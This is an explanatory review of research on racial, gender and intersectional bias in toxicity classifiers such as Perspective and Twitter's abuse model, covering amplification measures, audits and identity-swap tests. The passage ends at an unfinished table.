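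Suppose annotators add 10 percentage points to the rate of toxic labels for Black men, and wording typical of Black men raises the estimated probability that the author is a Black man from 0.2 to 0.8. The scores then reproduce 6 of the 10 points (10 × 0.6). The increase in probability cannot exceed 1, so this mechanism can only copy a bias or shrink it. Enlarging the bias requires something else, such as a threshold or a flaw in training.

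Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, studied when training enlarges a disparity. They inverted the colours of some images to create two artificial groups, and controlled how closely group was associated with label. Their neural networks consistently strengthened partial associations, but did not create one when the data had none.

Amplification was strongest early in training, because inverted colours were easier to recognise than the objects in the pictures. When the researchers swapped the two tasks, so that the label was easier to recognise than the group, the networks at first weakened the association. In another experiment, they blended a picture showing the group with one showing the class, and amplification appeared only when the group picture was more visible.

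AAE spellings are often easier to recognise than the difference between a joke and an insult, so these results suggest that toxicity classifiers could amplify a dialect disparity. Gender is harder to infer from a tweet, which may make amplification specific to Black men less likely. Both predictions are guesses, since the experiments used only images and two artificial groups.

A model trained on few examples of a group may learn what is typical of everyone else and apply it to that group. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show mathematically how standard training can produce such a "stereotypical" model. This model can be very close to the one that fits all the data, and they derive a lower bound on the additional training needed to get from one to the other. More data usually helps. Hall and colleagues found that amplification fell as the training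 set grew beyond a certain size. Amplification was also low in very small training sets, probably because the networks had not learned the association.

A model can also give too much weight to features that are only slightly informative. Leino and colleagues simulated data in which the two labels were equally common but many weak features pointed towards one of them. Logistic regressions trained on little data overweighted those features and predicted that label too often. The effect shrank as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 examples.

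AAE has many spellings and grammatical features that could each be weakly associated with toxic labels. Suppose a comment contains ten of them, and each actually multiplies the odds of a toxic label by 1.1. If the probability without them is 20%, the correct estimate is 39%. A model that slightly overestimates each multiplier as 1.2 would estimate 61% and flag the comment at a threshold of 50%, though no single word would look like the cause.

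Random mistakes by annotators affect a model differently from systematic ones. If annotators label a quarter of a group's harmless comments toxic, and nothing in the text predicts which, the model's best estimate of the probability of a toxic label is 0.25 for each comment. A threshold of 0.5 then flags none of them, and the disparity shrinks. But if most of the mistakes involve one spelling, and 60% of harmless comments with that spelling have a toxic label, the model will flag all of those comments.

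Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, found that training one model on two groups together can reduce a disparity caused by unequal label noise. They coloured images of digits red or green at random, then gave 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones a wrong label. Separate networks for each colour had very different error rates. A single network trained on both did about equally well on each, because colour had nothing to do with the correct answer and the network could learn from the cleaner red examples. Joint training would not help if annotators systematically misread one dialect.

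### How researchers measure amplification

For a toxicity classifier and two groups, the natural measure is the change in the gap:

amplification = gap in flag rates − gap in label rates

A positive value means the model enlarged the disparity in the labels, zero means the model left it unchanged, and a negative value means the model reduced it. In the first table, the three models score 0, +8 and −6 points. Amplification of an interaction can be measured the same way, by subtracting the interaction in the labels from the interaction in the predictions.

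Most published measures of amplification come from research on images, where a model may predict both an activity and a person's gender. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues introduced the first in 2017. It measures how much a group's share of a label's examples rises from the training data to the predictions. In their best-known example, as Leino and colleagues retell it, women were twice as likely as men to be the person cooking in the training pictures but five times as likely in the predictions, so women's share of the cooks rose from 67% to 83%.

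In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) criticised this measure because it mixes different kinds of amplification and ignores how common each group is. With two groups, it counts a group as associated with a label only if the group accounts for more than half of the examples with that label. If Black men wrote 20% of all comments and 40% of those labelled toxic, the measure would miss that they are overrepresented.

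Their replacement separates the effect of the group on the predicted label from the effect of the label on the predicted group. Only the first matters for a classifier that receives text and returns a toxicity score. For each group and label, one calculates:

Δ = P(model predicts the label | group) − P(data has the label | group)

The sign of Δ is reversed where the group has the label less often than average, and the results are averaged. In the second row of the first table, Δ for toxic labels is +6 points for Black men and −2 for white men, which becomes +2 when reversed. The average is 4 points, which is half the change in the gap, as it always is with two groups and two labels.

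*DPA* (2024), named after the alternative measure it proposes, shows that the directional measure is always zero when the labels are perfectly balanced between groups, however biased the predictions are. In that case no group is associated with either label, so all the signs are the same, and every rise in one label cancels an equal fall in the other. The simple change in the gap avoids this problem.

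Subramonian and colleagues define amplification differently again, by comparing errors:

amplification = error gap of one model trained on everyone / error gap between separate models for each group

A value above 1 means that training one classifier on all groups together widened the gap. Suppose separate classifiers have error rates of 12% for AAE and 10% for SAE, and a joint classifier has rates of 16% and 10%. The gap has grown from 2 points to 6, so the value is 6/2, or 3. In the researchers' mathematical model, the gap can widen even if the groups are the same size, particularly in models with more parameters than training examples. Stopping training early or penalising complexity kept the value near 1. This definition does not involve a label disparity, so a model can amplify bias by one definition and reduce it by the other.

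### BERT and the Davidson tweets

Maronikolakis and colleagues report both labels and predictions for race and gender together, which is rare. They trained BERT on a random sample of the Davidson tweets and gave its predictions for each combined group. They also trained it on a sample balanced by race and gender. The table shows the percentage of tweets that annotators labelled, or BERT classified, as offensive or hateful. These are flag rates, not error rates. The gaps and interaction are calculated from the published percentages.

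| | Labels | Predictions, random sample | Predictions, balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE masculine | 95.3 | 93.6 | 94.2 |
| AAE feminine | 93.2 | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| SAE masculine | 23.0 | 22.7 | 29.0 |
| SAE feminine | 50.0 | 54.4 | 47.7 |
| Gap, AAE masculine − SAE masculine | 72.3 | 70.9 | 65.2 |
| Gap, AAE feminine − SAE feminine | 43.2 | 42.6 | 46.1 |
| Gap, SAE feminine − SAE masculine | 27.0 | 31.7 | 18.7 |
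| Interaction | 29.1 | 28.3 | 19.1 |

With the random sample, BERT roughly reproduced the disparity between AAE and SAE masculine tweets, which was 72.3 points in the labels and 70.9 in its predictions. The gap between SAE feminine and SAE masculine tweets grew from 27 to about 32 points. The interaction barely changed in points. As an odds ratio, it fell from 5.0 to 1.8, but that figure depends heavily on the few AAE tweets that annotators or BERT labeled neutral.

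Whether BERT amplifies the disparity also depends on which label one counts. The share of AAE masculine tweets in the offensive category rose from 88.5% in the annotators' labels to 91.2% in BERT's predictions, and the gap with SAE masculine tweets grew from 69.1 to 71.9 points. The share of AAE masculine tweets in the hateful category fell from 6.8% to 2.4%, which took it from 3.2 points above the SAE masculine share to 1 point below it.

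This fits the threshold mechanism. BERT assigns each tweet to its most likely category, which for AAE tweets is nearly always "offensive". The model is also poor at recognising hateful tweets. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hateful tweets it finds with the share of its hateful predictions that are right, was 0.53.

None of these changes is firm evidence, because the labels and predictions cover different samples of tweets. The label percentages describe the whole dataset, while the predictions come from models trained on part of it. If the predictions covered a tenth of the dataset, the usual size of a test set, each SAE group would have only about 125 tweets, and the margin of error for the gap between those groups would be about 11 points, more than twice the observed growth in that gap. To measure amplification properly, researchers would have to compare labels and predictions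 for the same tweets.

For the balanced sample, Maronikolakis and colleagues chose 3,000 AAE and 3,000 SAE tweets, and 1,750 masculine and 1,750 feminine ones. They added 8,000 tweets with no assigned race or gender, which they call neutral. These can't all have had the label "neutral", since the Davidson dataset contains only about 4,200 tweets with that label.

Balancing almost removed the overall difference between genders. The model trained on the random sample classified 34% of masculine and 28% of feminine tweets as neutral, while the one trained on the balanced sample classified 25% of each that way. The gap between all AAE and all SAE tweets stayed about the same, at 48 points before balancing and 50 after.

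The gap between AAE and SAE masculine tweets narrowed from 70.9 to 65.2 points because the model flagged more SAE masculine tweets, 29.0% instead of 22.7%. It also flagged slightly more AAE masculine tweets, so the change did not help the group that was worse off.

There was little reason to expect balancing to do more, because the researchers kept each group's original proportion of labels, so nearly all the AAE tweets in the balanced sample were still labelled offensive. They suggest that the remaining racial gap comes from biased annotation, which adding or removing tweets in this way does not correct. They also balanced race and gender separately, which does not guarantee equal numbers in the four combined groups.

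### Classifiers trained on five datasets

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, a 2019 study by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, examined more datasets but only one attribute. The researchers trained a logistic regression on each of five labelled collections of tweets: Davidson, Founta, two by Waseem and colleagues, and one by Golbeck and colleagues. They then tested the models on 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly used language associated with Black neighbourhoods and 14.5 million by people who mostly used language associated with white neighbourhoods. They repeatedly drew 1,000 tweets from each group and recorded how many each model assigned to each category.

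| Training data | Predicted category | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

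Every model flagged Black-aligned tweets more often in these categories. The one clear exception among the other categories was "racism", which the Waseem and Hovy model almost never predicted for either group.

Comparing these ratios with those in the training labels does not show whether the models amplified or reduced the disparities. In the Founta dataset, by Maronikolakis and colleagues' figures, annotators labelled AAE tweets hateful 3.6 times as often as SAE tweets, compared with a ratio of 1.8 in the model's predictions. In the Davidson dataset, annotators labelled AAE tweets hateful only about half as often as SAE tweets, yet the model predicted hate speech 2.6 times as often for Black-aligned tweets. The ratios aren't comparable because the labelled tweets came partly or entirely from searches for offensive words, while the models scored ordinary tweets, and because the two studies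 assigned tweets to groups differently.

The Davidson reversal shows how a model can produce a racial disparity opposite to the one in its labels. The reclaimed slur discussed in the previous section appeared in about 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets containing it, the Davidson model predicted hate speech slightly less often for the Black-aligned ones (58% against 65%). But because the word was so much more common in Black-aligned tweets, it accounts for about 1.2 points of the 3-point gap in hate speech predictions. For the Founta model, it accounts for about 1.9 points of a 5-point gap.

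One word accounts for about two fifths of the gap in both models, and other differences account for the rest. The researchers acknowledge that some of those may be real differences in how often people wrote abuse, since the test tweets were unlabelled. They also suspected that innocuous features of AAE had become associated with negative labels, but did not examine which features the models used.

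Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 large language models the same sentences in AAE and SAE to avoid differences in content. Eighteen of them rated the AAE versions as more toxic. These ratings cover a single attribute, and we can't tell whether the models amplified a disparity, because prompted models have no task-specific training labels to compare the ratings with. But researchers increasingly use such models to label data, and a classifier trained on those labels could copy or enlarge the dialect disparity in them.

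### Uneven training data and random label errors

Elsafoury and Katsigiannis (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, describe "overamplification" as one of the most important causes of unfair toxicity classifiers. They measure it as the difference between the number of training comments about marginalised and non-marginalised groups, on the theory that a model will exaggerate the contexts in which an identity appears most often. They do not compare the model's predictions with its labels.

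They trained three language models on Civil Comments and compared this measure with gaps in error rates for gender, race and religion. For one model, ALBERT, the measure's correlation with the gap in false positive rates was 0.988. But that correlation is based on only three data points, one for each attribute, and one that high would arise by chance about one time in ten. For BERT, the measure had almost no correlation with that gap.

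Their attempt to fix the problem is more informative. They copied comments and replaced the identities so that, for example, Black, white and Asian people appeared in the same contexts. After the models were trained on the expanded dataset, the false positive gap shrank in eight of nine comparisons, and all three became slightly better at separating toxic from non-toxic comments. The exception was RoBERTa's gap for race, which rose from 0.3 to 1.8 points.

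The swaps also gave each group within an attribute the same share of toxic labels. The improvement could therefore come from removing the disparity in the labels, balancing the contexts, or both, so it does not show that the original models amplified that disparity. The researchers swapped one attribute at a time and did not report results for combined groups.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) studied label errors by randomly flipping up to 30% of labels, first in the test data and then in the training data, and measuring how the results changed for the largest and smallest groups. They used five datasets, including Civil Comments, whose comments they grouped by sex.

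The main outcome was calibration. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 70% of comments with a score of 0.7 have a toxic label. In every dataset, flipping the same proportion of labels changed the calibration error more for the smaller group. On one set of income data, flipping 10% of the test labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. Mislabeling even 5% of the training data could noticeably change the results for small groups. In a separate experiment on images, training methods designed to tolerate label errors protected the majority at low error rates, but not the minority.

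Combined groups are smaller than the groups that form them, so they may be more sensitive to label errors, but the text experiment did not test any combined groups. Random label flips also differ from the harsher labels that annotators give AAE tweets, because flipping labels at random would not make a model stricter towards one group in particular.

Random errors in test labels can make a classifier's error rates look different between groups when they are the same. Suppose a classifier has a false positive rate of 5% and catches 80% of toxic comments in each of two groups, and that 10% of comments are toxic in the first group and 40% in the second. If 10% of the test labels in each group are wrong, an auditor would measure false positive rates of 5.9% and 10.2%, a gap of about 4 points. The gap appears because the second group has more toxic comments that annotators mislabelled as harmless,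 and the classifier's correct flags on them count as false positives.

### Combinations of attributes

In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023) tested whether models amplify associations with combinations of attributes. They studied images, and the attributes they combined were objects, activities or physical traits, not identities. For example, in one collection of pictures, people unloading something are more often men, and so are people indoors, but people unloading something indoors are more often women.

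In a controlled experiment, researchers marked the corners of digit images with white pixels. Each mark alone was equally common in two groups, but some combinations were not. The first group accounted for 80% of the training images with one pair of marks, and 92% of the predictions with that pair. Measures that consider one attribute at a time showed no amplification.

The researchers then analysed three collections of photographs and concluded that combinations produce more amplification than single attributes. However, their measure ignores the sign of each change, so a model that weakens an association gets the same score as one that strengthens it by the same amount. *DPA* criticises the measure because it reports positive amplification in all cases. When Zhao and colleagues kept the signs in their version of the 2017 measure, the average was negative in all three collections, at −16.3,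 −2.4 and −8.4 points, which means that the models changed the associations with combinations a great deal but weakened them on average.

One of their findings does bear on attempts to repair toxicity classifiers. On one dataset, a method that selects a less biased training sample brought the amplification score for single attributes closer to zero but raised the score for combinations of attributes from 14.5 to 17.2. An audit that examines race and gender only separately could miss a similar side effect in a toxicity classifier.

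### Which claims researchers have tested for Black men

Of the toxicity classifier studies discussed here, only the one by Maronikolakis and colleagues lets us compare labels with predictions across race and gender. It suggests that BERT copied most of the disparity between AAE and SAE masculine tweets from its labels. It does not show that BERT enlarged the disparity, but the samples are too different to rule out that BERT modestly enlarged or shrank it.

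There is much better evidence that classifiers reproduce a dialect disparity in their labels, but only for race or dialect as a single attribute. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a 2026 review, still relies for this claim on the 2019 studies by Sap and colleagues and by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber. Any claim that models amplify bias against Black men in particular is inferred from these single-attribute results, from theory or from experiments on images.

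A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers would need comments with both ordinary and trusted labels, written by people who had reported their race and gender. They could train a classifier on the ordinary labels for some of the comments, then run it on the rest at several thresholds. Comparing its flags with the ordinary labels would show whether the model had enlarged the disparity or the interaction, and comparing them with the trusted labels would show how many harmless comments by Black men it had wrongly flagged.

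## Why comments that name several identities are wrongly flagged

A classifier can wrongly flag a comment because of the identities the comment names, regardless of who wrote it. Researchers can study this error with sentences they write themselves, so they don't have to guess anyone's race or gender.

### Perspective's scores in August 2017

The best-known examples come from a Vermont librarian, Jessamyn West. In 2017, the magazine *Wired* used Perspective to analyse 92 million comments and concluded that Vermont had the most toxic commenters in the United States. West then typed short self-descriptions into Perspective to find out what it treated as toxic. Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported the results, including a score of 87% for "I am a gay black woman". Jiang and Vosoughi (2020), in *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, give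 a longer list, from which these scores come:

| Phrase | Score | Score with "gay" added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am a man | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| I am a woman | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| I am a black man | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| I am a black woman | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.02 |

The phrase that names the most identities has the highest score, but "gay" adds 0.24 to the score for "woman" and only 0.02 to the score for "black woman". Similarly, "black" adds 0.43 to the score for "woman" but only 0.21 to the score for "gay woman".

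The increases have to shrink somewhat because a score can't exceed 1. Changing "man" to "woman" adds 0.22 and inserting "black" adds 0.60, so the two together would take "I am a black woman" to 1.02. But the increases also shrink when measured in odds, which have no upper limit. Adding "gay" multiplies the odds (the score divided by one minus the score) by 2.7 for "woman" and by 1.2 for "black woman". The interaction between "black" and "woman" is −0.17 as a difference and 0.49 as an odds ratio, so on both scales Perspective's score for the combined phrase, though very high, is lower than its scores for the separate words would predict.

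Even a small increase matters if it pushes a score over the threshold. A site that flagged everything above 0.86 would have flagged the gay black woman's sentence and none of the others. At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective would have passed "I am a woman" and "I am a white man" (0.66) but flagged "I am a white woman" (0.77). An audit that changed one word at a time would have missed this problem, although the interaction in the scores is again negative.

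Naming more identities did not always raise the score. Engadget's reporter got 0.77 for "I am a black trans woman with HIV", less than the 0.85 for "I am a black woman". The scores also didn't reflect how insulting the words are. In Jiang and Vosoughi's list, a sentence with a word long used as a slur for lesbians scored 0.60, lower than "I am a white man".

None of these scores is a false positive rate, which would require a threshold and a large sample of harmless comments. West's phrases were also much shorter than most real comments, and users had noticed that Perspective tended to give short texts higher scores. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) describes a way to get closer to a real rate: run Perspective on tweets by members of the US House of Representatives that mention identities such as "transgender" or "Jewish", and count every flag as a false positive. This assumes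 that politicians never post anything toxic, which is doubtful.

### How identity words become evidence of toxicity

Jigsaw had checked the quality of its training labels before users found the problem. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a second audit found that most training comments containing identity terms for race, religion or gender were correctly labelled toxic, but there were too few harmless comments with the same words. The model therefore learned to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity. *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) reports a similar explanation from an anonymous source, who added that comments with such phrases often contained swear words.

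So a classifier can make this mistake even if no annotator is prejudiced. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 training comments are toxic, and "gay" appears in 300 toxic comments and 200 harmless ones. Then 60% of comments with the word are toxic, compared with 10% of all comments. If a new comment contains "gay" and nothing else informative, a model that has learned these proportions will give it a score of about 0.6.

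Now suppose that "black" has the same counts. Each word is 13.5 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. A model that treats the two words as independent evidence would multiply the odds of toxicity by 13.5 for each:

odds with both words = 1/9 × 13.5 × 13.5 ≈ 20

That gives a score of 0.95, even if no comment in the training data contained both words. But if the two words usually appeared in the same abusive comments, the second would add little evidence, and a model that had learned this would barely raise its score for the second word. Perspective's shrinking increases look more like this second case, though the scores can't prove it.

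A presentation by Jigsaw also attributes the bias to an imbalance in the data, and gives examples of ordinary sentences that a carelessly trained model rates as too toxic. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, and a plain definition of a Muslim scored 0.46.

Developers could correct the imbalance in the example by adding 2,500 harmless comments containing "gay", so that 300 of 3,000 comments with the word, or 10%, are toxic. They could also make each of the 200 existing harmless comments count 13.5 times in training, which is known as up-weighting. This produces the same proportions but gives the model no new examples of how people use the word. Roberts's source said that Jigsaw was adding more context to its training data. According to Jiang and Vosoughi, Jigsaw's later training material describes up-weighting the harmless comments.

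Adding harmless comments to correct the bias against each identity word separately may not correct the bias against a combination. If 20 training comments contain both "gay" and "black" and 15 of them are toxic, adding thousands of harmless comments with only one of the words still leaves 75% of the comments with both words toxic. A model that can recognise combinations could still learn to treat the pair as a sign of toxicity. Jiang and Vosoughi raise a related concern that removing 40% of the bias against a group, on average, may help some members a lot and others not at all.

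### What later tests of Perspective found

Jiang and Vosoughi queried Perspective again in 2020 and found that its scores for the 2017 phrases had clearly improved, but that it still produced many false positives and false negatives. The new scores they published are for tweets, so it's unclear how far the score for "I am a black woman" had fallen. Nobody can rerun the 2017 model to check because, as Hartmann and colleagues note, Jigsaw updated Perspective without keeping separate versions.

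AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reported the same type of error in its own test. It also reported that the New York Times had run a similar experiment and told its human moderators the results. Telling moderators is a sensible precaution, but it only helps on sites where people review the flags.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) used Perspective to score text written by language models. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all passages from a standard model but in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. For a model trained on text filtered for toxicity, the word appeared in 30.2% of the flagged passages. The filtering had presumably removed much of the obvious abuse, so passages with identity words made up a larger share of what Perspective still flagged.

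One of the researchers then read 50 passages and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. The 32% is a rough estimate because one person judged so few passages. It is the share of flags that were wrong, not a false positive rate. These results concern single words.

### Perspective's scores for different groups of users

Jiang and Vosoughi also examined whether Perspective scored tweets differently depending on who wrote them. They collected the usernames and profile descriptions of 3,000 active Twitter users, and three crowd workers guessed each user's age, race and gender. They assigned a user to a group if at least two workers agreed. They then scored up to 3,200 recent tweets by each user and compared the groups' scores.

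The scores differed significantly between all six pairs of racial groups (Black, white, Asian and Latinx) and between eight of ten pairs of age groups, but not by gender. *A Critical Audit of Accuracy and Demographic Biases within Toxicity Detection Tools* (Jiang, 2020), the undergraduate thesis behind the audit, uses Crenshaw's idea of intersectionality as its framework. But the audit analyzed race and gender separately, so it has no results for Black women or Black men.

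The published tables contain p-values, which measure how surprising a difference would be if the groups were really the same, but not how large the difference is. The p-values may also be too small, because many of the tweets came from the same people.

The result for gender is also weak because the workers in the main audit had only text to judge from. In a separate experiment with 100 profiles, Jiang and Vosoughi found that crowd workers' agreement about gender changed significantly when they could read a profile's text but not see its pictures. If the workers in the main audit often guessed wrong, a real gender gap would have looked smaller than it was.

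Most of the tweets with scores of at least 0.8 were short and contained a swear word, and Jiang and Vosoughi considered the vast majority of them false positives. A tweet that swore in surprise at a spider web scored 0.91. They concluded that the gaps by race and age had more to do with profanity than with identity, since some groups swear more than others. They also found higher scores for tweets with features of African American English. The profanity explanation is plausible, but they based it on reading the highest-scoring tweets and did not calculate how much of the racial gap would remain among tweets without swear words. They also had no toxicity labels for the tweets, so they could compare groups' scores but could not calculate any group's false positive rate.

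### Twitter's own abuse model

The most detailed evidence on false positives on a real platform comes from Twitter's own staff. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) audited a model that detected "marginal abuse", meaning tweets that were unpleasant but did not break Twitter's rules. Twitter left these tweets up but stopped recommending them to people who didn't follow the author. It also used the model's scores to rank replies and to ask users to reconsider a tweet before posting it. A false positive therefore reduced the author's audience.

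Twitter's training data had the same kind of imbalance as Perspective's. Twitter took 386,590 tweets from a random sample weighted by views, and annotators labelled 2% of them abusive. It took another 128,068 because its existing model had given them high scores or because users seemed likely to report them, and 30% of those were abusive. The second sample supplied most of the abusive examples, but the model had helped select its own training data. In that data, tweets containing words already associated with abuse were more likely to be abusive than tweets containing the same words on Twitter as a whole.

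Yee and colleagues did not start with a list of identities. They compared the model's decisions with human labels, then trained a second, simpler model to predict from a tweet's words whether it was a false positive. Of the 6,313 words in the vocabulary, they examined the 350 that most strongly predicted a false positive, and sorted many of them into themes:

- identity terms, such as "gay", "black", "muslim", "woman" and "white"
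- slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed
- words people use to object to prejudice, such as "racist" and "privileged"
- countries, politicians and political labels
- sexual terms and swear words, including swear words that AAE speakers use as ordinary grammar

The simpler model compared false positives with all other tweets, including correctly flagged ones, so a word's high position on this list doesn't measure its false positive rate. Yee and colleagues also relied on the annotators' labels, which may be biased themselves, especially for reclaimed slurs and AAE.

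They then tried Jigsaw's remedy, adding random tweets that contained each keyword in the non-political and non-sexual themes, about 46,000 tweets in total, and retraining the model. They measured the results with the three AUCs described earlier. The most relevant is the BPSN AUC, which falls when harmless tweets with a keyword score higher than abusive tweets without it.

| Measure | Before | After |
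|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst keyword, BPSN AUC | 0.317 | 0.264 |
| Gap between best and worst keyword, subgroup AUC | 0.162 | 0.148 |
| Gap between best and worst keyword, BNSP AUC | 0.110 | 0.098 |
| AUC for a random sample of tweets | 0.963 | 0.961 |

The gaps narrowed with little loss in overall performance, and the researchers concluded that the new model was better. But they called the improvement minimal and could not calculate confidence intervals for the gaps, so part of it may be due to chance. The BPSN AUC rose for some keywords and fell for others, and the researchers found no explanation for which ones improved.

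The added tweets may themselves limit how well the remedy works. By the published counts, annotators labelled about 18% of them abusive, compared with 2% of the ordinary sample. The keywords include slurs and swear words, and some of these words are evidence of abuse, at least according to the annotators. A model trained on perfectly representative data would still give tweets with those words higher scores on average.

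The audit covered only single words, so its list could not have included "black woman". A tweet about black women counted once in the results for "black" and once in those for "woman". Yee and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds the most common problems and may miss harm to smaller communities, including people with several marginalised identities.

### Stereotypes about the groups named

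Imbalanced data explains why identity words raise scores, but some words raise them much more than others. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) tested whether classifiers' errors follow common stereotypes. They used a theory from social psychology that people judge groups by warmth (whether a group seems friendly) and competence (whether it seems capable).

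In their first study, 857 American adults rated eight groups, including women and African Americans, on warmth and competence, then labelled 56 posts that mentioned those groups. Participants applied 3% more hate speech labels to posts about a group for each extra point of competence they gave it on an eight-point scale. Warmth ratings made no significant difference.

The second study used 27,665 posts from Gab, labelled by trained annotators. The researchers estimated stereotypes by measuring how closely the word for each group was associated with words for warmth and competence in Wikipedia text. The annotators applied fewer hate speech labels to posts about groups associated with competence, the opposite of the first result. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that training made these annotators more alert to attacks on marginalised groups, or that Gab users attacked those groups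 more often.

In the third study, they trained three types of classifier 100 times each, on different random samples of these posts. All three produced more false positives for groups associated with coldness or incompetence in the language data. For the classifier based on BERT, a one-unit increase in competence went with 20% fewer false positives, and a one-unit increase in warmth with 8% fewer. The unit is presumably a standard deviation, since the highest raw competence score was only 0.22. Results for false negatives were inconsistent. Posts about groups seen as competent had fewer false negatives with BERT but more with RoBERTa, a related model.

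The paper's "false-positive ratio" divides the number of wrongly flagged posts by all posts that name the group, including hateful ones, so it differs from a false positive rate. For BERT, this ratio averaged 0.58, and the equivalent ratio for missed hate speech averaged 0.12. If these figures are right, BERT misclassified about 70% of the posts naming an average group. That seems implausibly high, so the comparison between groups is probably more reliable than the figures themselves. The significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence, because each post appeared in about 20 of the 100 test samples.

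These results don't show that stereotypes caused the errors. In the second study, posts about groups associated with incompetence carried more hate speech labels, and a classifier trained on them would learn to associate those groups' names with hate speech for the reason Google gave. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to compare groups whose names appear equally often in hateful posts. They also studied one identity at a time. The 5,535 posts that named a group contained 7,550 mentions of groups, so many posts named more than one, but the paper has no separate results for those posts.

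### Language models and changes to two identities

Newer research on language models does change two identities at once, though not in toxicity classification. *HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automates identity-swap tests. The tool replaces words for race, gender or body type in an existing text and checks that the grammar still matches the original. It then compares the model's answers for the original text, for versions with one change and for a version with both. The researchers call a bias "hidden" if only the double change alters the answer, because tests of one attribute would miss it.

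The tests covered 18 models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In 14.6% of tests with two changes, the model gave a different answer than it had for the original. About one in six of those cases, or 2.4% of all tests with two changes, was hidden. Four of the five tasks involved classifying legal documents. The fifth, judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, is the closest to toxicity classification. In that task, the answer changed in 5.4% of tests, and 28% of those cases were hidden.

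In one hidden case, GPT-3.5 called a review negative when the tool replaced only "British" with "Pakistani" or only "people" with "trans women", but positive when the tool made both replacements. The tool counts a change in either direction as bias, so these percentages don't show how often a combined group was treated worse.

A hidden change can also occur without an interaction in the underlying scores. In Perspective's 2017 scores, the sentence stayed below 0.7 when "man" was changed to "woman" or to "white man", but rose above 0.7 when it was changed to "white woman". This is hidden bias by Souani and colleagues' definition, although the combined score was lower than predicted from the separate increases.

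In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten more recent models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on ComFair, a benchmark of 479,066 items. They added identities to test items that mentioned only one, for example changing "a man and a woman" to "an Asian man and an Asian woman". The models had to recognise stereotypes, choose between answers, continue a text or join a conversation. They did not have to judge whether a comment was toxic. The closest task was recognising stereotypes, which is also a yes-or-no judgement about a sentence.

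On that task, adding a race to items about gender changed many answers. When the researchers added "Black", Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 34% of the items it had previously answered correctly and corrected 44% of its earlier mistakes. Its F1 score was 0.47 with no race added, 0.64 with "Black" and 0.35 with "White". Adding "Black" raised the F1 score of nine of the ten models and left the other unchanged, while adding "White" had mixed effects.

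Any extra word might change a model's answer, so Zhang and colleagues also inserted the neutral word "standing" in a smaller test of five models. On average, "Black" raised F1 by 0.10 and "White" by 0.02, while "standing" lowered it by less than 0.01. This suggests that the models' answers depended on race and not just on sentence length. Zhang and colleagues say they used the answer-choosing task, but adding the gains for "Black" to the published scores on that task would put three models above the maximum of 1, so the smaller test must have used different items from those behind the published scores.

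A higher F1 score does not necessarily mean fewer false positives. One model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.891 on the gender items whichever race the researchers added, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If 80% of the items were stereotypes, a model that called every sentence a stereotype would get that score with a false positive rate of 100%. If adding "Black" makes a model more likely to answer "stereotype", its F1 score could rise while it wrongly flagged more harmless sentences about Black men and women.

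## Why abuse aimed at some groups is missed

A classifier that relies on identity words and slurs will have trouble with abuse that contains neither. For example, ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset, includes the claim that the amount of melanin in people's skin determines their worth. The claim is plainly racist, but it contains no slur or name of a race. Researchers call this implicit hate speech, a term that also covers abuse expressed through sarcasm, metaphor or stereotypes.

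Implicit attacks are harder to catch than explicit ones, even when they name their target. Röttger and colleagues found that Perspective caught almost all of HateCheck's explicit declarations of hatred but missed 15% of implicit insults, such as a speaker saying they would never date a member of the group. It also missed 32% of hateful sentences in which numbers replaced some of the letters.

### What commercial services miss

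In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services on four datasets in 2024. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit abuse, while ToxiGen and SBIC, a collection of posts that express stereotypes, contain more implicit abuse. Each cell gives the false positive rate and then the false negative rate, in per cent.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
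|---|---|---|---|---|
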